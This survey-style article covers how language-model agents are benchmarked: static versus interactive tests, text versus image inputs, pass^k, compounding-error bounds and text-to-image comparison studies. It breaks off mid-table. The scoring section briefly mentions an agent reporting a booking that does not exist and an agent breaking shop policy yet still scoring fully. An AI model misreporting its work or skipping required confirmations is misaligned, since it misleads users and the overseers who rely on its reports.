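# Static text-only benchmarks and dynamic multimodal environments for evaluating language-model agents

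## What static, dynamic, text-only and multimodal tests are

A language model is a program that continues a text, and many current models also accept images. A language-model agent is a model that works toward a goal over several steps by choosing an action, reading the result and choosing again. The model only produces text, so a program called the scaffold feeds it information and carries out the actions it writes. An agent's score therefore measures the model and scaffold together, as Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, explains in its guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*.

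A benchmark is a standard set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. In the simplest kind, the model receives a written question and gives one answer, which a program compares with a stored one. Such a test is static because the researchers fix its inputs in advance and nothing the model does changes them. A test is text-only if the agent receives all its information as text, and multimodal if the agent also receives images, video or sound. A dynamic environment is a test world whose state changes during the task, through the agent's actions, on its own, or both.

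Suppose an airline cancels a traveler's evening flight. The traveler photographs the departure board, sends the photo to an agent and asks for the cheapest way to reach the same city tonight. The agent has to read the board, look up other flights, check what the airline's rules allow for this ticket, and make a booking. Other stranded passengers are also rebooking, so seats sell out and fares change while the agent works.

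### Scoring an agent

The verifier is the procedure that decides whether the agent completed the task. It can be ordinary code or a second model acting as judge. It should check the state of the environment rather than the agent's account of it, since an agent can report a booking when the airline's database holds no reservation. In *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of customer-service tasks, code compares the database at the end of the conversation with the one a correct solution would produce. It also checks that the agent's messages contain the facts the customer needed. Each check scores 0 or 1, and the reward is their product, so failing either one fails the task. Yao and colleagues concede that an agent can still get a full score after breaking the shop's policy, for example by processing a return without asking the customer to confirm.

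Agents also behave differently from one run to the next, so Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at the same task. If it succeeds in c of n trials, the estimate for that task is C(c,k)/C(n,k), the share of groups of k trials that contain only successes. The benchmark score is the average over tasks. Three successes in four trials give 3/6, or 0.5, for k = 2. The older measure pass@k, the probability of at least one success in k attempts, is 1 for the same trials.

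The difference can be large. GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024, completed about 61% of τ-bench's retail tasks on a single try, but its pass^8 was only about 25%. If every task had been equally hard, it would have succeeded eight times in a row only about 2% of the time, so it must have been dependable on some tasks and unreliable on others.

### The decision process behind a task

Researchers who build agent tests mostly use the same formal model, the partially observable Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, observations, a transition function and a reward. A state is a complete description of the world at one moment. For the stranded traveler, it includes every seat and fare in the airline's system, the existing reservation, and whatever the traveler wants but has not yet mentioned. An action is anything the agent can do, such as running a search, pressing a button or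 sending the traveler a question. The transition function T gives the next state from the current state and the action, s′ = T(s, a). "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and the action, not on earlier history. The reward is the verifier's decision.

"Partially observable" means that the agent receives only an observation, never the state itself. An observation function determines what the observation contains. *A Systematic Survey of Text Worlds as Embodied Natural Language Environments* (2021) gives two examples. The contents of a locked container stay unknown until the agent unlocks it, and a cup of tea feels "hot" to the hand but measures 70°C on a thermometer. Similarly, the departure board shows that a flight is cancelled but not whether the next one has free seats, so the agent has to run a search to find out.

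*How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) describes the hidden state in τ-bench as having two parts: the database, and the user's identity, preferences and progress through the conversation. A database action always has the same result in the same state, but the same message to the user can get different replies because another language model plays the user and writes a new reply each time. Each reply may reveal a little more of what the user wants.

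Each kind of test simplifies a different part of this setup. A single-answer static test has no transition function, since the agent observes once and answers once. Often it also removes partial observability. *NATURAL PLAN* (Zheng, Mishra and colleagues, 2024) put the output of Google Flights, Google Maps and Google Calendar in the prompt, so that the model had full information and nobody had to build a tool environment. The model only had to find a plan that fit the constraints, but this was still hard for the models of the time. GPT-4 solved 31.1% of the trip-planning problems, and every model scored below 5% on trips with ten cities.

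A text-only test simplifies the observation function, because a person or program has already described the world in words. In the rebooking case, the agent would read in the prompt that the flight is cancelled instead of having to find the right line on a photographed board. A test that waits for the agent simplifies the transition function, because the state changes only when the agent acts.

### Four properties behind the two labels

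The terms "static" and "text-only" cover at least four properties. A benchmark can be realistic in one and artificial in another, so the terms don't describe a single scale from artificial to realistic.

The form of the observation is the most visible of the four. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023), a set of working copies of websites, lets the agent receive a page as raw code, a screenshot or an accessibility tree. An accessibility tree is a text description of the elements on a screen, originally for screen readers, which read pages aloud to blind users. Each entry gives an element's role (such as a link), text and properties. A button may appear as the number 1582 followed by "Add to Cart", and the agent presses it by writing a click command with that number.

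Set-of-marks is a compromise between picture and text. *VisualWebArena* (Koh, Lo and colleagues, 2024) uses a script to draw a numbered box around every interactive element in a screenshot. The agent looks at the image but names its target by number, so it does not have to work out a button's pixel coordinates.

Neither an accessibility tree nor set-of-marks would give the agent the text on the departure board. An accessibility tree lists a photograph as an image, with a description if the page's author wrote one, and set-of-marks at most adds a number to it. Tree data is also incomplete or missing in some applications, which is partly why the main experiments in *OS-Omni* (2026), a benchmark of long computer tasks on several operating systems, use screenshots alone.

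Tests also differ in whether the agent's actions change what it observes next. If they do, the agent and the test form a closed loop. Recorded material doesn't allow this. *InteractiveWorld* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) points out that the first-person videos in earlier tests of wearable assistants stay the same whatever the model says. Recordings of people using websites have the same limit, because an agent can visit only the pages saved during data collection. *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) objects that scoring agents on whether they match the recorded actions assumes one right way to do each task and penalizes correct alternatives. For example, an agent that checked the airline's rules before searching for flights could lose marks if the person in the recording did these steps in the opposite order.

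A closed-loop environment is synchronous if it waits for the agent between actions, and asynchronous if it keeps changing while the agent thinks. Waiting is realistic for many tasks. *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (2026) gives coding and most computer use as cases where the environment is naturally still between actions. In rebooking, however, the state can change between the agent's observation and its action, so the cheapest fare on the screen may no longer exist when the agent presses the button. The same is true of the booking tasks in *Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), where cinema seats disappear during the purchase.

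The remaining property is whether the environment differs between test dates. A snapshot is a copy of a website or other environment saved on one date. Xie and colleagues restore a whole virtual computer from a snapshot before each task. On a live website, two teams testing a month apart see different pages, and an agent's tools can also change between tests. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) covers tool servers that change over time, and keeps the selection of servers fixed for each task to isolate the effect of those changes.

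Change during a task is different from change between dates, though the two are easy to confuse. A simulated airline could sell out the same seats at the same seconds in every run, making it asynchronous but repeatable. A live timetable page may stay the same during a task and look different the next week. OSWorld includes a mixed case, in which the right answer depends on a current fact, such as a paper's citation count, and the verifier fetches the value at the moment of scoring.

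### Static or dynamic, text or multimodal

A test can be text-only or multimodal, and static or dynamic depending on whether it has a closed loop, which gives four combinations. NATURAL PLAN is static and text-only. *ReasonMap* (2025) is static and multimodal. It gives the model a detailed image of a transit map and asks it to work out routes, although some models can answer certain questions from prior knowledge and textual cues. *MapTab* (2026) extends the idea with 328 metro and travel maps, each with tables of numerical values. It shuffles the table rows for every question so that models can't infer from their order which stations are neighbors.

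The airline half of τ-bench is dynamic and text-only, and resembles the rebooking example. It has 300 flights between 20 US cities, 2,000 reservations and a written policy. In one task, a customer wants to change a basic economy flight, which the policy forbids, so the agent has to refuse and offer to cancel and rebook instead. VisualWebArena is dynamic and multimodal. Its 910 tasks are set on a shopping site, a forum and a classified-ads site, and every task requires looking at images. In about a quarter of them, the request itself includes a picture, as the traveler's does.

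| | Text-only | Multimodal |
|---|---|---|
| Static | NATURAL PLAN, by Zheng and colleagues: plan a trip from flight data in the prompt | *ReasonMap*: find a route on an image of a transit map |
| Dynamic | τ-bench, by Yao and colleagues: change bookings in a database while talking to a simulated customer | VisualWebArena, by Koh and colleagues: shop, post and search on websites with pictures |

None of the four benchmarks covers the whole rebooking task. The two dynamic ones stay unchanged until the agent acts, so no seat sells out while it thinks. Yao and colleagues describe τ-bench's conversations as dynamic, while Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026), in *Gaia2*, count τ-bench among the benchmarks that change only when the agent acts. Both are correct, because a conversation can be dynamic even if nothing changes between the agent's actions.

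Many dynamic tests are also text-only. Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026) call *AdaPlanBench*, their household-planning benchmark, dynamic, but its agent exchanges only text. In *Benchmark for Planning and Control with Large Language Model Agents*, Jobs, Vieira da Silva and colleagues (2025) criticized static, text-based planning tests for leaving out execution, and built a simulation in which the agent stacks blocks and can fail. The simulation draws the blocks on a screen for human onlookers, but the agent receives the scene as structured text. A good result in a dynamic environment therefore does not necessarily show how well an agent handles images. Neither images alone nor interaction alone can explain a gap between NATURAL PLAN and VisualWebArena scores, because the two benchmarks differ in both, and in their tasks.

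"Dynamic benchmark" also has an unrelated meaning, a test whose questions a program generates afresh at each evaluation so that a model cannot have memorized them from its training data. The paper *Static Benchmarks Are Broken* argues for such tests, citing sharp drops in scores on two question sets, MMLU and GSM8K, when testers reorder the answers, rephrase the questions or add distracting details. These tests need not be interactive, since a newly generated puzzle about fares is still a fixed text once the model receives it. Interactive tests can also be open to memorization, as with τ-bench, whose tasks are public and could end up in training data.

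### Validity and reproducibility

Whether these simplifications matter depends on what a score is meant to show. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) treats a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent a phenomenon. In GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer. Construct validity is how well a test measures the ability its makers say it measures. A rebooking test that supplies the flight table in the prompt has weak construct validity if most real failures come from misread boards and outdated fares.

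Predictive validity is how well a score forecasts performance in the setting one cares about. Static trip puzzles might rank agents in the same order as real rebooking does, simply because stronger models are better at both, without revealing that every agent misreads photographs. The ranking may be enough for choosing between two agents, but not for deciding whether to trust either with a credit card.

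Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences and found that 53.4% of the articles presented evidence of construct validity. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. 31.2% of the articles compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting, the kind of comparison most directly relevant to prediction.

Reproducibility, the ability of another team to run the same test and get the same result apart from chance, is easier to achieve with frozen websites than with live ones. Zhou and colleagues hosted their own copies of websites because live sites block automated visitors and change their content and configuration without notice, which makes comparisons over time unfair. However, a frozen site cannot test how an agent copes with such changes. Test designers have no settled rule for balancing reproducibility against realism. NIST's *Towards Best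 Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which the US standards agency opened for comment until March 2026, describes consistent practices for validity and reproducibility as "only beginning to emerge."

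## Theoretical reasons why scores on fixed tests may not carry over

Many fixed tests of agents consist of recordings of people or strong models completing a task. At each step, the tester shows the model the recorded situation, asks for the next action and compares it with the recorded one. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) cites as examples Mind2Web, which covers websites, and AndroidControl, which covers phone apps. The next step follows the recording, whatever the model answered. A model that picks the wrong date on an airline's website loses one point and then sees the flights for the right date. On the live site, it would see flights for the wrong date and might book one.

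*Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation* (2026) proposes a partial remedy, which is to include the model's own earlier reasoning in the history for each step where its action matched the recorded one. After a mismatch, the test returns to the recording, so the model still never faces the consequences of its own mistakes.

### The compounding-error bound

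Researchers in imitation learning, which trains a program to copy an expert's decisions, worked out how much this can matter. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the cost of errors can grow with the square of the task's length. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the result as

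J(π) ≤ J(π\*) + T²ε

Here π is the agent's policy (its rule for choosing an action in each state), and π\* is the expert's. J is the expected total loss over a run of T steps, where the loss at each step is between 0 and 1, for example 1 for every wrong step. The error rate ε is the probability that the agent's action differs from the expert's, averaged over the states that the expert visits. A recorded test measures ε, so a score of 95% means that ε is 0.05.

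The square comes from multiplying two worst cases. Along the expert's path, the agent departs from the expert's choice at most Tε times on average, so the probability of at least one departure is also at most Tε. Until its first departure, the agent is in the same state as the expert would be and incurs the same cost. Afterward it may reach states the expert never visited, where ε does not measure its errors and every remaining step could cost 1. At most T steps remain, so the extra cost is at most Tε × T.

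Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which the growth really is quadratic for small ε. It behaves like a chain of yes-or-no answers, each based on the one before, so a mistake makes every later answer wrong until another mistake cancels it. The expected number of wrong answers is T/2 − [1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1)]/(4ε) + 1/2. With ε = 0.05 and T = 20, this is about 6, compared with 1 if the tester supplies the correct previous answer each time. The general bound at these values is 20, the total number of steps.

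The growth is slower if mistakes are easy to undo. Ross and colleagues also prove that

J(π) ≤ J(π\*) + uTε

where u is the largest extra cost that one wrong action can cause if the expert takes over straight afterward. To see why, imagine that the agent acts for the first few steps and the expert finishes the task. Moving the handover one step later adds cost only if the agent errs at that step, and then adds at most u. It takes T such moves to get from a run by the expert to a run by the agent, so the total is at most uTε. If the expert can repair any mistake within a few steps, u is a small constant and the cost grows in proportion to T. If a mistake ruins everything after it, u can be as large as T, and the square returns.

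In this second bound, however, ε is the error rate over the states that the agent itself visits, which a recorded test does not measure. Growth is therefore slow only if mistakes can be undone and the agent stays accurate after making one.

Many actions of deployed agents seem reversible. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a Claude model classified nearly a million tool calls (an agent's requests to run a program or use an outside service) and judged only 0.8% of them irreversible. This average is less reassuring for a task like rebooking, where the last step may be paying for a non-refundable ticket.

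### A worked example

Suppose rebooking takes 20 steps and an agent gets each one right with probability 0.95, independently of the others. If a single unrepaired error makes the task fail, an agent that repairs none of its errors succeeds with probability 0.95^20, or about 36%. An agent that notices and repairs half of its errors has a 0.025 chance of an unrepaired error at each step, so it succeeds with probability 0.975^20, or about 60%. Both agents would score 95% on a recorded test, because the test never gives either one a chance to repair a mistake.

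Small differences in step accuracy become large differences in task success as tasks get longer. An agent that cannot repair errors would complete about 82% of 20-step tasks at 99% step accuracy, but only 36% at 95%. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) calculate the task length at which success falls to a chosen rate s, which is ln(s)/ln(p) for step accuracy p. For a success rate of 50%, this is about 14 steps at 95% accuracy and 69 steps at 99%. They argue that tests of short tasks can therefore make progress look slower than it is.

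The example assumes that every step is equally hard, which is unlikely. If step accuracy is instead 99% on half the tasks and 91% on the other half, the average is still 95%, but the agent without repairs succeeds on about 48% of tasks rather than 36%.

Predicting performance on long tasks from accuracy on single steps also assumes that errors are independent. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word, and asked them to keep a running total as words arrived. The task required no planning, and nearly all the models got the first step right. But by turn 15, even the best model in the main comparison, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. The more wrong totals the researchers wrote into the record of earlier turns, the lower the models' accuracy was at turn 100. Larger models had the same weakness, but Qwen3 models that reasoned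 before answering did not. The effect may therefore matter less for current agents, most of which reason before answering.

If any error is fatal, this effect leaves the 36% unchanged, because a run with an error has already failed. It lowers the 60%, because an agent may be less accurate after a mistake even if it repaired it. *Robots That Take Initiative* (2026) models the extreme case, in which each error adds a fixed amount k to the error rate. An agent with a starting error rate of ε₀ therefore fails at every step once it has made (1 − ε₀)/k errors. With a starting rate of 5% and an increase of 19 percentage points per error, this takes five errors.

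Researchers disagree about whether the risk of failure rises or falls during real tasks. Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) proposed that agents face a constant risk of failure for each minute a human would need for the task. This is the same compounding model with minutes in place of steps. Ord gave up the hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) because Gus Hamilton had found that a falling risk fit better. Agents did better on long tasks than a constant risk predicts, and worse on short ones.

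But Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that curves of success against task length are not enough to settle the question. A mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant risk of failure, produces the same kind of curve, because most successes on long tasks come from the easy ones. Running each task several times helps to separate the explanations by showing how much tasks differ. Zhao applied this method to public data from METR, an organization that measures what AI agents can do. For five leading models in an earlier release of the data, the results were evidence against a constant or falling average risk. In a later release, the answer depended on how METR had obtained the human completion times. The method also assumes that a long task is like a short one continued, which cannot be confirmed from the data.

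### Why theory does not fix the size of the gap

*GUI-Libra* (2026), a study of agents that operate screens, connects the two kinds of score directly. If an agent can fail only by taking at least one invalid action, then

live success ≥ 1 − H × C × (1 − M − η)

H is the number of steps, and M is the share of recorded actions that the agent matches. C measures drift as the largest factor by which the agent visits any state more often than the recordings do, and it equals 1 if there is no drift. η is the probability that the agent takes a valid action that the recorded test marks as wrong.

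With 20 steps, a 95% match, no drift and no valid alternatives, the guaranteed success rate is 0. If three of the five percentage points of mismatch were valid actions, the guaranteed rate rises to 60%. If the agent also visits some states twice as often as the recordings do, it drops to 20%. The test score is the same in all three cases because the test measures neither drift (C) nor valid alternatives (η). The formula also assumes that the agent never reaches a state missing from the recordings, which is hard to guarantee on a live website. Using another agent's logs instead of human recordings does not solve this. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) describes direct estimates from such logs as "severely biased," because two agents visit different states.

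An agent that learned only from recordings can avoid quadratic growth under some conditions. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) proved in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that the gap between the learner's performance and the expert's can grow in proportion to T if the expert always acts the same way in the same state, the learner uses the same rule at every step, and training uses the logarithmic loss, which is standard for language models. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the share of the reward that the learner lost was no larger in long episodes than in short ones.

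Interaction can make a task easier. A fixed question that asks for a whole plan forces the model to guess what each step will reveal, while a live agent can see the result of one step before choosing the next. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Planning Benchmark*, asked 12 models either for a complete plan or for only the next one to three actions, with the results of earlier actions provided. All 12 did better when given the results. GPT-4o was correct 57.6% of the time with results and 19.5% when writing complete plans, while GPT-5 was correct 77.4% and 74.5% of the time. Part of the difference must come from the shorter answers. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that newer models adapted to their mistakes much better than an older GPT-4, which tended to repeat failed actions. Agents still struggled where the environment gave no clear feedback.

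I expect compounding errors to matter more than feedback in long tasks with serious mistakes and weak feedback, and feedback to matter more where errors are visible and easy to fix.

Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, reviewed 27 papers and concluded that failures compound nonlinearly with task length and that success on sub-tasks does not reliably lead to success on the whole task. Even the simple model with a constant error rate predicts this pattern, so the pattern does not show which mechanism causes it. Identifying the mechanism requires experiments that run the same task in fixed and interactive form.

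### What a text description leaves out

Scores may not carry over even for a single step, because whoever writes the text version of a task also decides which facts matter. In a rebooking task, the prompt might list four alternative flights and quote the applicable fare rule, while the traveler's photo might show forty flights and the rule might be somewhere in a long policy page. With the text version, the model can assume the facts it is given are relevant and only has to combine them.

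Choosing which tools to use can be a large part of a task's difficulty. When Sun and colleagues added irrelevant tools to the list a model could plan with, the share of complete plans that were correct fell for 10 of the 12 models. GPT-5's share fell from 77.3% to 55.4%.

Leaving out perception can also change which agent scores higher. Suppose one agent reads departure boards correctly 80% of the time and plans correctly 90% of the time once it has the facts, while another does so 95% and 80% of the time, respectively. If the two abilities are independent, the first agent completes 72% of tasks and the second 76%. A text-only test would measure only planning, so the first agent would score 90% and the second 80%, even though the second completes more tasks.

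Psychologists would say that the text test lacks content validity, which Bean and colleagues describe as whether a task covers all the important aspects of what it is supposed to measure. Their example is an exam written for students without calculators. It uses convenient numbers, so a model's score on it does not predict how the model handles larger ones. A prompt that contains only the relevant facts simplifies the task in a similar way. Repeating the test does not help, since, as *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out, a benchmark can produce the same score each time while consistently missing part of the ability.

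The strength of this objection depends on what the test's makers say it measures. A text prompt is adequate for testing planning from complete information, but the score is weak evidence of planning ability in general. Bean and colleagues found that in 61.2% of the benchmarks they reviewed, the phenomenon being tested was defined as a combination of several abilities, and that 47.8% of the definitions were contested. They recommend stating which aspects of the phenomenon a test excludes and measuring its components separately. They also recommend that a benchmark measure only the phenomenon it is meant to test. A screenshot test of planning also has a validity problem if most failures come from badly aimed clicks.

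### The case for fixed text tests

Sun and colleagues' main argument for their benchmark is that end-to-end success depends on tool use, recovery from errors and the stability of the environment as well as the quality of the plan, so researchers often cannot tell from a failed run what went wrong. With a fixed question, they can hold everything else constant and examine the plan alone. The results can also be useful in interactive settings. When three models revised their plans using the benchmark's criteria, they carried out tasks better in two simulated environments.

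Fixed tests are also inexpensive to run, so they can include more tasks and give more precise results. With 100 tasks and a success rate near 50%, the standard error is 5 percentage points, so a difference of a few points between two agents may be chance. With 2,500 tasks, the standard error is 1 point. Running 2,500 written questions is easy, while 2,500 live bookings would need accounts, payments and a way to undo them. However, only 16% of the benchmarks Bean and colleagues reviewed came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. Fixed tests also give every model identical inputs, and another team can repeat them years later.

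Text is also the normal input for many real agents. A program that books flights through an airline's software interface receives flight data as text. Software engineering, where agents mostly read code and error messages, accounted for nearly half of the tool calls in Anthropic's sample. *Intelligence without Robots*, a 1993 reply to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, argued that operating systems and databases are real environments, and that they let researchers study planning without first solving perception and movement. The argument supports text-only tests more than static ones, because the software agents it describes act on incomplete information and plan as they go.

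Short tasks weaken the compounding argument as well. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the builders of 86 deployed or pilot systems, found that 68% of the agents take at most ten steps before a person intervenes. At 95% accuracy per step, an agent completes ten steps without an error about 60% of the time, and the person may catch the errors in the other runs. Only 5 of the 20 systems studied in depth needed to respond in real time. But some agents now work alone for longer. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the median stretch of work lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

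## Experiments that replace text with images

The most direct way to measure how much worse a model performs with images is to give it the same task twice, once in text and once as an image. Researchers have done this with puzzles, household tasks and exam questions.

The text and image versions of a task are not always equivalent. A picture of a typed question contains the same information as the text, but a photograph of a kitchen has no exact equivalent in words. If a model does worse with the photograph than with a description, it may have misinterpreted the image, or the description may have supplied details that the model would otherwise have had to identify.

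### Puzzles and household tasks

*VisGym* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) contains 17 environments in which a model acts on images, including mazes, jigsaw puzzles and a simulated robot arm. After every action, the model receives a new image and a short written message about what the action did. It has 20 or 30 steps to finish, depending on the task and its difficulty. Gemini 3 Pro did best of the 12 models tested, completing 46.6% of the easy tasks and 26.0% of the hard ones.

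For four of the puzzles, Wang and colleagues drew the same scenes with typed characters so that a model could play without images. They tested four models on both versions. GPT-5 did better with text on most of the puzzles, often with a success rate three to four times higher. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better with text on one puzzle, worse on another and about the same on the other two. Qwen3-VL-235B and GLM-4.5V, two open-weight models (which anyone can download and run), struggled with both versions, so better image perception alone would not have been enough for them to do well.

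The pattern reversed in one puzzle, which asks the player to correct an equation made of matchsticks. All four models did much better with the image. The text version built each large digit out of many small characters, with irregular shapes and spacing, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the models could not recognize the digits. Text helps when it states the facts directly, as a list of flights does, but it can hurt when the model has to reconstruct a shape from it.

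Another VisGym experiment kept the images but removed the written feedback, such as the message that the model had hit a wall. Average success fell for all four models, which were poor at working out from the images alone whether a move had been valid. VisGym's main scores therefore reflect some help from text, even though the tasks are visual. In the rebooking example, such a model would do better with an airline system that returns a written error than with a page that ignores an invalid click.

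Wang and colleagues also tested the models' visual perception more directly. They showed the models a picture of the finished puzzle at the start, which should make the task easier, and on most puzzles it did. But GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse on two of the five puzzles, often stopping while their picture still visibly differed from the goal. The researchers then showed Gemini 2.5 Pro pairs of starting and finished pictures and asked whether the two looked identical. It wrongly answered yes for 80% of the pairs from one of these two puzzles, 57% from the other, and 18%, 2% and 0% from the remaining three.

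ALFWorld, a simulated home where an agent does chores such as heating food and putting it away, also exists in both forms. The text version lists the objects in view and reports the result of the last action, while the visual version shows what a camera would see. *RoboAgent* (Xu, Zheng and Mu, 2026) cites earlier results in which GPT-4o completed 24.0% of the tasks with images and, depending on the set of tasks, 78.6% or 83.6% with text. The comparison is rough because the scores come from other teams' papers and the setups may have differed. The text version also names every visible object, so the agent never has to recognize a mug by sight.

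Xu and colleagues trained a much smaller model on household tasks. It completed 77.6% with images and 92.1% or 94.0% with text, a gap of about 15 points rather than more than 50. After training on expert demonstrations, the model completed only 44.8% of the visual tasks. This rose to 73.1% when the researchers added corrected examples from the model's own runs, a method from Ross, Gordon and Bagnell's work on compounding errors. Xu and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to better searching, such as looking first where an object is likely to be. The corrected examples also trained the model to recognize objects, but better recognition was probably not the main reason for the smaller gap.

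### Exam questions as images

Single questions allow tighter comparisons than these tasks, because the model cannot end up in different situations in the text and image versions. *VISTA-Bench* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,500 questions, each presented both as text and as a picture of that text. For 1,000 of the questions, the model also receives a photo or diagram, which is the same in both versions.

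Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 81.9% with text and 80.3% with images of text. This 1.6-point drop is a net difference of 24 questions, some of which may be due to chance. GPT-5.2 dropped by 11.7 points, from 69.5% to 57.8%. Larger models did not always lose less. MiMo-VL-7B-RL, a small open-weight model, lost only 0.3 points, while NEO-9B-SFT, another small model, lost 31.0.

Legibility explains part of the loss. GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking lost 3.1 points overall, but 7.7 when the text was very small and 9.2 when it imitated brush handwriting. It lost almost nothing when the lettering was large and standard. Across 18 models, the average loss was 15.2 points on questions with no accompanying photo or diagram and 10.5 on the others. Liu and colleagues suggest that a photo or diagram helps a model interpret words it has read badly.

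*TokenSwap* (Hua, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) replaced only some of the words in each question, using pictures of the things themselves. In one question, pictures replaced the words "cards," "aces" and "gas tank." Its 1,516 questions are adapted from MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, and contain an average of 4.6 pictures each. All 42 models did worse with the pictures, by between 4.2 and 47.4 points and by 19.6 on average. Models trained to reason before answering lost an average of 10.1 points, and the others lost 25.5. Among the commercial models, Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 98.4% to 92.6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 97.6% to 91.4%.

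A picture takes up far more of a model's input than the word it replaces, so the longer input might have caused the drop. Hua and colleagues checked this by restoring the original words and adding blank white images of the same size. The nine models they tested scored within one point of their scores on text alone, which rules out length as the main cause.

Another version of the test replaced each word with a picture of the written word, so the model saw the letters "gas tank" instead of a gas tank. Seven of the nine models scored 0.4 to 7.0 points lower with these pictures than with text, and most of their loss came only with pictures of the things themselves. GPT-5.1 scored 98.0% with text, 97.6% with pictures of words and 90.3% with pictures of things. The other two models, both weak, lost nearly as much with pictures of words as with pictures of things.

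Some of the remaining loss may come from ambiguous pictures. Two people who chose each picture's meaning from four options were right for 92.0% and 89.2% of the pictures. If about one picture in ten is unclear, a question with four or five pictures has more than a one in three chance of including an unclear one. Hua and colleagues tried to limit this by keeping only questions that a model could still answer from written captions of the pictures. But in a comparison on 376 questions, models scored 4.6 points higher on average with pictures made for the purpose than with pictures from an existing collection, which often contained distracting details. The models' ranking stayed largely the same, so the test is more reliable for ranking models than for measuring how much they lose.

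### Failure to see or failure to reason

These losses have three competing explanations. The model may misread the image, read it correctly but reason less well from it, or write out less reasoning when the input is an image.

A model may score lower when text is shown as an image because it misreads the words, or because it reads them correctly but answers less well from an image. One way to separate these causes is to have the model copy out the text in the image and then, in a new request, answer from its own copy. If it misread the image, the copy will contain the mistakes and the score will stay low. If it read the image correctly, the score should return to the text level.

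Lau, Nguyen and Low (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Enough*, did this with 500 mathematics problems and four small open-weight models. The models lost 7.2 points on average when the problems were images, and recovered essentially all of the loss when they worked from their own copies. Lau and colleagues split the loss into two parts:

text − image = (text − copy) + (copy − image)

The first difference on the right is the number of points lost in reading the image, and the second is the number lost by reasoning from an image instead of from text. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 75.5% with text, 70.9% with images and 76.4% with its copies. It therefore lost nothing in reading (−0.9 points, which is within chance) and 5.5 points by reasoning from the image.

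The researchers also point out that 92% of this model's wrong answers were on problems it had copied correctly. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the model copied 97% of all the problems correctly, so most of its wrong answers would fall on these problems whatever the cause. It also fails about a quarter of the problems when it receives them as text. The recovery with copies is more informative, but copying is a different task from solving, and a model may read less carefully when it isn't asked to copy.

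Liu and colleagues used separate text-recognition software to transcribe the images, which recovered only part of the drop in score caused by replacing text with images. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 59.1% on their questions with the original text, 52.3% with images and 56.0% with the software's transcripts. With transcripts from Tesseract, an older program, it scored 33.2%. The result of this kind of experiment therefore depends on the quality of the transcripts.

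Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Reading, Not Thinking*, found a simpler cause for some very large losses: the model skipped the working when given images. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 93.6% with text and 30.7% with images. Its answers across all their tests averaged 618 characters with text and 32 with images. When it first copied the problem out as text and then solved the copy in a new request, it scored 94.8%. Among 4,195 wrong answers from several models, the share of calculation errors rose from 11.1% with text to 16.7% with images, while the shares for faulty knowledge and faulty logic hardly changed. This is what one would expect if the models knew how to solve the problems but did not write out the steps.

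The two papers seem to disagree, since Lau and colleagues report that answer length does not explain the loss they measured. The difference may come from the instructions, because Lau and colleagues told the models to reason step by step. Qwen3-VL-8B lost less than 5 points in their tests, compared with 63 in the other paper. The problems were different, so the comparison is not exact, but it suggests that missing reasoning causes the largest losses and that a smaller loss remains even when the model reasons.

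In Hua and colleagues' experiments with pictures of things, asking for step-by-step reasoning did not reliably reduce the loss, which grew by about 3 points for one version of Qwen3-VL and shrank by about as much for a larger one. Together with the small loss from pictures of words, this suggests that the models' main difficulty was recognizing what the pictures showed.

Newer models still score lower when text is shown as an image. Lau and colleagues tested Gemini 3.6 Flash, which Google released in July 2026. Its score fell from 95.9% to 93.8% on the mathematics problems and from 82.0% to 77.8% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Two open-weight models from 2026, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.6-27B, lost 10.1 and 8.3 points on the science questions. The researchers limited every answer to 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words), which may have cut short the long reasoning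 newer models normally do.

### One model, very different losses

GPT-5.2 appears in three of these papers, and its results show how much the loss depends on the test.

| Questions | What the image contains | Text | Image |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, tested by Sun and colleagues | The whole question | 92.3% | 90.9% |
| MMLU questions in VISTA-Bench, by Liu and colleagues | The whole question | 83.2% | 70.2% |
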